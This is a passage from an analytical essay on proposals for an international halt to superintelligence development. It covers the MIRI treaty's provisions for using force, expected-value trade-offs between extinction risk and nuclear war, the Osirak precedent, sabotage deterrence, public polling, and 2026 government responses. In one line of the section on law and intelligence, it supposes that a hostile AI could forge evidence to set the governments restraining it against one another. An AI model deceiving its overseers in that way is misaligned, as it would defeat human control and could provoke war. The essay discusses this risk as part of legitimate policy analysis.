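The MIRI report repeats Article XII almost word for word in an appendix, but its main text is milder. In the main text, countries start with diplomacy and sanctions and may then turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development". The notes to the appendix name narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues considered leaving force implicit, as similar agreements often do. They decided against it because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

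The council's membership is a bigger difference. In the draft treaty, a majority of 15 members can condemn an improper strike. On the report's two-member council, the United States and China, the treaty members best able to carry out a strike, could each block a finding against themselves. Neither version of Article XII mentions nuclear weapons, so the rule against first use depends on Yudkowsky's own statements and the general requirement of proportionality.

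Article XV lets a state leave the organisation with twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, members may still attack it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for the handover. They had in mind North Korea, which withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

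### Weighing extinction against nuclear war

On a simple count of lives, threatening force is worthwhile if

reduction in extinction risk × deaths in an extinction > added risk of nuclear war × deaths in a nuclear war.

Suppose, for illustration, that extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people alive and that a nuclear war would kill 5 billion, mostly through famine. Suppose also that the threat of force removes a tenth of whatever extinction risk the reader believes in and adds one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war.

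| | Reader who thinks extinction 90% likely | Reader who thinks extinction 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in extinction risk | 9 points | 0.1 points |
| Expected deaths averted | 747 million | 8.3 million |
| Expected deaths from the added nuclear risk | 50 million | 50 million |
| Largest nuclear risk worth adding | about 15 points | about 0.17 points |

The two readers reach opposite conclusions from the same inequality. With these numbers, the threat breaks even if the probability of extinction is 6%. The 10% in the MIRI report would favour it, though only by 83 million expected deaths to 50 million. TIME reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky put the figure at 99%, so much of the disagreement over airstrikes comes from disagreement over that estimate. Future generations also matter, because nuclear war, unlike extinction, would probably leave survivors. The reader at 1% would favour the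 threat if extinction counted as the loss of more than 50 billion lives, about six times the number now alive.

An actual strike is harder to justify than a threat that works. Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, or 250 million expected deaths. The reader who thinks a superintelligence, once built, has a 90% chance of killing everyone should order the strike only if the data centre has more than about a 3% chance of producing one that nobody else would have built. The reader who puts the risk at 1% should never order it, even if the data centre were certain to succeed. A cluster slightly over the legal limit has far less than a 3% chance, so even somebody who largely agrees with Yudkowsky should not want to bomb every violator.

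Yudkowsky's example in 2026 was North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would warn the country and then destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for it. He also would not let fear of retaliation allow one country to "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth". He sees a strike as a way to protect the whole ban, which matters more to him than stopping a single data centre.

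That increases the benefit, but the other government can reason the same way. If it lets foreigners bomb its territory, it shows that its nuclear weapons deter nobody. It may also expect further demands once it gives in to the first. The United States would hardly dismantle OpenAI because China had threatened to bomb it. Vice wrote that an American or Chinese strike on the other's data centres would certainly start a war, and under today's conditions that is plausible. Yudkowsky's plan puts both countries on the same side, which removes the most dangerous case but leaves the risk of war with Russia or any other nuclear power that stays out.

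### Law, intelligence and the Osirak precedent

Article XII justifies pre-emptive force by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may develop later. A data centre is not an armed attack, and its owners may believe that it threatens nobody. The Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto that.

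The treaty's bar on reprisals would bind only members, which would have agreed to the rules. Countries that never joined would have made no promise not to retaliate, yet that promise matters most for them because they are also likely targets.

Evidence is also weakest in non-member states, which have no duty to admit inspectors. Satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are computing. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, as a precedent for acting against forbidden weapons programmes. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had already destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. A hostile AI could also forge evidence to turn the governments restraining it against one another.

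Osirak is a mixed precedent. Yudkowsky argues that without the strike Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also pushed it onto a slower technical route. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

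A country that lost a data centre might likewise hide the next one, but it would have more trouble replacing the chips if the treaty's members controlled the supply. Force might therefore gain more time against AI than it did against Iraq. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1981, and neither did the targets of the other operations Scher and colleagues list, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. None of these cases shows how a nuclear power would respond.

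### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang arrive at some of the same measures by different reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, or lose control of it, if that power could stop the project first. The threatened power could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

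Their scheme does not need a treaty or a general halt. Countries could keep developing AI as long as nobody made an aggressive bid for dominance. It is easier to start than Yudkowsky's plan because it relies on what governments already want. But it would not satisfy him, since ordinary competition would keep making AI more capable, and several cautious rivals could still reach superintelligence without knowing how to align it.

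The threshold for sabotage is also vague. A bid for dominance is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, because it may look like any other large training run until it is nearly finished. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, but acting on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary commercial project. A numerical limit such as the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP would be clearer, but only if rivals agreed on the number and let one another check compliance.

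## Would governments adopt a halt, and should they?

On 30 March 2023, the day after the op-ed appeared, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy quoted its line that "literally everyone on Earth will die" at a White House briefing and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre said the government already had a process for handling AI risks. Yudkowsky had not expected any government to adopt his policy, and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for an agreement did not exist.

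By then the idea had a larger audience. The book became a bestseller at once, and Yudkowsky and colleagues list admirers including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy in Congress. David Shariatmadari in the Guardian found the book clear but hard to accept, while Stephen Marche in the New York Times compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker's *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying* (The Atlantic, 2025) argued that such warnings help AI companies by exaggerating how powerful their products are.

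The public seems to favour something vaguer than the halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its more than 100,000 signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute also polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

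The 64% combines people who want proof first with people who want a permanent ban, and the question did not mention inspectors, airstrikes or lost medicines. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, support varied with the wording, from 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found 51% in favour and 25% opposed that spring. These polls suggest that a politician could back a halt without alienating most voters, but they don't show that voters would still want one after hearing about its drawbacks.

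### Would rivals stop too?

The usual objection is that China would carry on. The MIRI report estimates that an American halt alone would gain about six months, which supports this objection. Scher and colleagues accept the objection and conclude that the two countries have to stop together. They expect an American-Chinese coalition to bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where offers fail. They also propose building up to the full agreement in stages.

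Introducing a halt in stages would let two governments test whether they keep small promises to each other before they make large ones. But stages take time, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes monitoring harder, because chips spread and AI may begin to speed up its own development. If the governments distrust each other, they may need to move so slowly that the plan fails.

China may not be harder to persuade than the United States. The country that is ahead in AI would lose more from a halt, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), an account of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. But Xi's remark committed him to nothing,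 and a country that is behind has good reason to recommend caution to the one ahead.

Scher and colleagues also point out that people can want a halt without fearing a hostile AI, since a halt would prevent AI from causing mass unemployment and terrorists from misusing powerful AI. That widens the possible coalition, but someone who mainly fears unemployment would probably settle for much less than a worldwide ban.

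### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a global ban would need a global government to enforce it, and that such a government would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that as computing gets cheaper, states would have to keep tightening their controls to stop people from building the banned systems.

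Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would make authoritarian rule easier in some ways, but they think continuing on the present course would do so more. AI can give a police state cheap surveillance and propaganda, and whoever controls the most advanced systems, perhaps a few people at one AI company, could become more powerful than any inspectorate. The comparison is fair if the alternative is an unregulated race, but it is less convincing if the alternative is milder regulation, since a government could also prevent a company from seizing power by supervising it closely while letting it continue developing AI.

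Under the treaty, inspectors would enter data centres and interview researchers, but there would be no world government and most people would never meet an inspector. That could change within about four years, because better algorithms might force the chip limit down to home computers unless officials watched researchers closely enough to prevent such advances. Belrose's objection is therefore fairly weak against a halt of a few years, but much stronger against the three decades Yudkowsky suggested.

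### Would the halt ever end?

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably become permanent. The essay attributes AI progress to the steady improvement of chips (Moore's law) and a huge rise in investment. It argues that investment depends on momentum, so investors who fled during a pause might not come back, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. The essay reverses the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

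In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace finds it hard to understand the fear that a halt would become permanent. Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that the MIRI report cites, compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. She also thinks it matters far more to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much.

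The disagreement comes down to three quantities. Let *r* be the amount by which the halt lowers the risk of extinction, *q* the chance that it never ends, and *f* how bad a world without superintelligence is as a fraction of how bad extinction is. Leaving aside the cost of a temporary delay, the halt is worthwhile if

*r* > *q* × *f*.

In the earlier example of an imperfect halt, *r* was four percentage points. Someone who thinks never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction (*f* = 1) should reject that halt if it has more than a 4% chance of becoming permanent. Someone who thinks never building it is a tenth as bad as extinction could accept up to a 40% chance.

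Setting *f* close to 1 needs justification. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive would eventually die, but they would have children and grandchildren, which extinction would prevent. A value that high makes more sense for someone who thinks nearly all the value of the future lies in things only superintelligence could achieve, or who cares mainly about people alive today and expects AI to cure ageing.

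The historical evidence on *q* is mixed. Biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed under new rules the next year, but many countries stopped building nuclear power stations and did not start again for decades. AI has many eager customers, which supports Grace's view, but the design of the halt supports wolajacy's. The draft treaty's limits on chip research might stop even Moore's law, and under the MIRI report's mutual veto, a government that wanted to restart would need its rival's consent or have to leave the agreement.

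### Slowing down instead

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before developers may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Under the proposal, the government could also block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

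Amodei shares Yudkowsky's worry about losing control of AI and, like him, wants governments to be able to stop a company from training a model. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Yudkowsky's case depends on denying that developers can build AI safely. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a company's care would only slightly delay its failure.

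Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. If it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed.

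The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, was scathing about Amodei's proposal to slow it down. In response to Amodei's first essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrects the 50 to 85.

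Lifland's group is closer to Yudkowsky's position than Amodei is. It wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown, possibly modeled on the MIRI agreement. The group also uses Amodei's point about China to argue for an international deal. It argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States cannot do it by slowing down alone. If China refused every deal, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Yudkowsky would not resume, because he thinks superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it.

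In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Amodei does more to assert his confidence in careful engineering than to justify it. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. That weakens the case against a short American pause, though it can't support an indefinite one.

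### Should one company stop alone?

Another dispute began that autumn among people who would all welcome a global halt. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a position he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters hold that companies that take alignment seriously should stop building advanced AI whatever their competitors do, and that employees of those companies should quit. They also hold that a country that understood the danger should restrict AI without waiting for others.

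Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in the fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his description, careful companies extend their lead, pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous, spend the remaining time on safety, and release an aligned AI before the careless companies catch up. Nobody could carry out this plan if the careful companies stopped now.

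Buterin objects that this amounts to racing ahead because "we are the good guys". He would judge a strategy by what happens when everyone follows it. Chinese developers can believe just as sincerely in their own good intentions, in which case both sides would race. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but points out that a mutual pause had always been his first choice.

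Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander chose a weak version of the idea to attack. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) proposes that a leading company stop its research into more capable AI, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition, and it would risk only part of its lead. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are following, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

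Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, concedes that many of the ways humanity might survive depend on Plan C, but doubts that calls to stop harm that plan much. People who quit and say why also raise the alarm, which helps with Plan A. He thinks reasonable versions of these calls probably help both plans, though he is unsure.

This disagreement depends partly on how likely humanity is to survive without a halt, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a global halt has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a halt and a 50% chance without one. The overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54%. If calls to stop raised the chance of a halt to 15%, they would still do net harm if they lowered the chance of survival without a halt from 50% to less than about 47.6%. So Alexander has good reason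 to worry about small losses to the fallback. But for someone who gives humanity only a 5% chance without a halt, the overall chance is 13.5%, and raising the chance of a halt to 15% would make up for that 5% falling to zero.

Yudkowsky and Soares are in roughly the second position. They want Plan A and do not believe in Plan C. They agree with Alexander about the best outcome, but with his critics about how little there is to lose. They have little reason to think one company's withdrawal would help directly, because competitors would buy its share of the chips, as Yudkowsky expects them to do when a company collapses. For them, stopping alone is valuable almost only if it makes a treaty more likely.

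### What governments have done by December 2026

Governments have begun to respond to the year's incidents, but not by limiting training. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in the one-page accord, the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and he vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

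A few days earlier, during Xi's state visit, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both announced the deal, in which neither country promised any limits on AI.

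On 30 November the British Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact would be broader than the American accord, involve many countries and come closer to addressing Yudkowsky's concern, but it would supervise AI development rather than stop it.

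None of these measures would cap a training run, register a chip or admit a foreign inspector to a data centre. The incident channel is probably the most useful to anyone who wants a halt, because the draft treaty's complaint procedure would need something like it. But a hotline is much easier to agree on than inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but the Soviet Union did not accept extensive inspections of its missile sites until the treaty of 1987.
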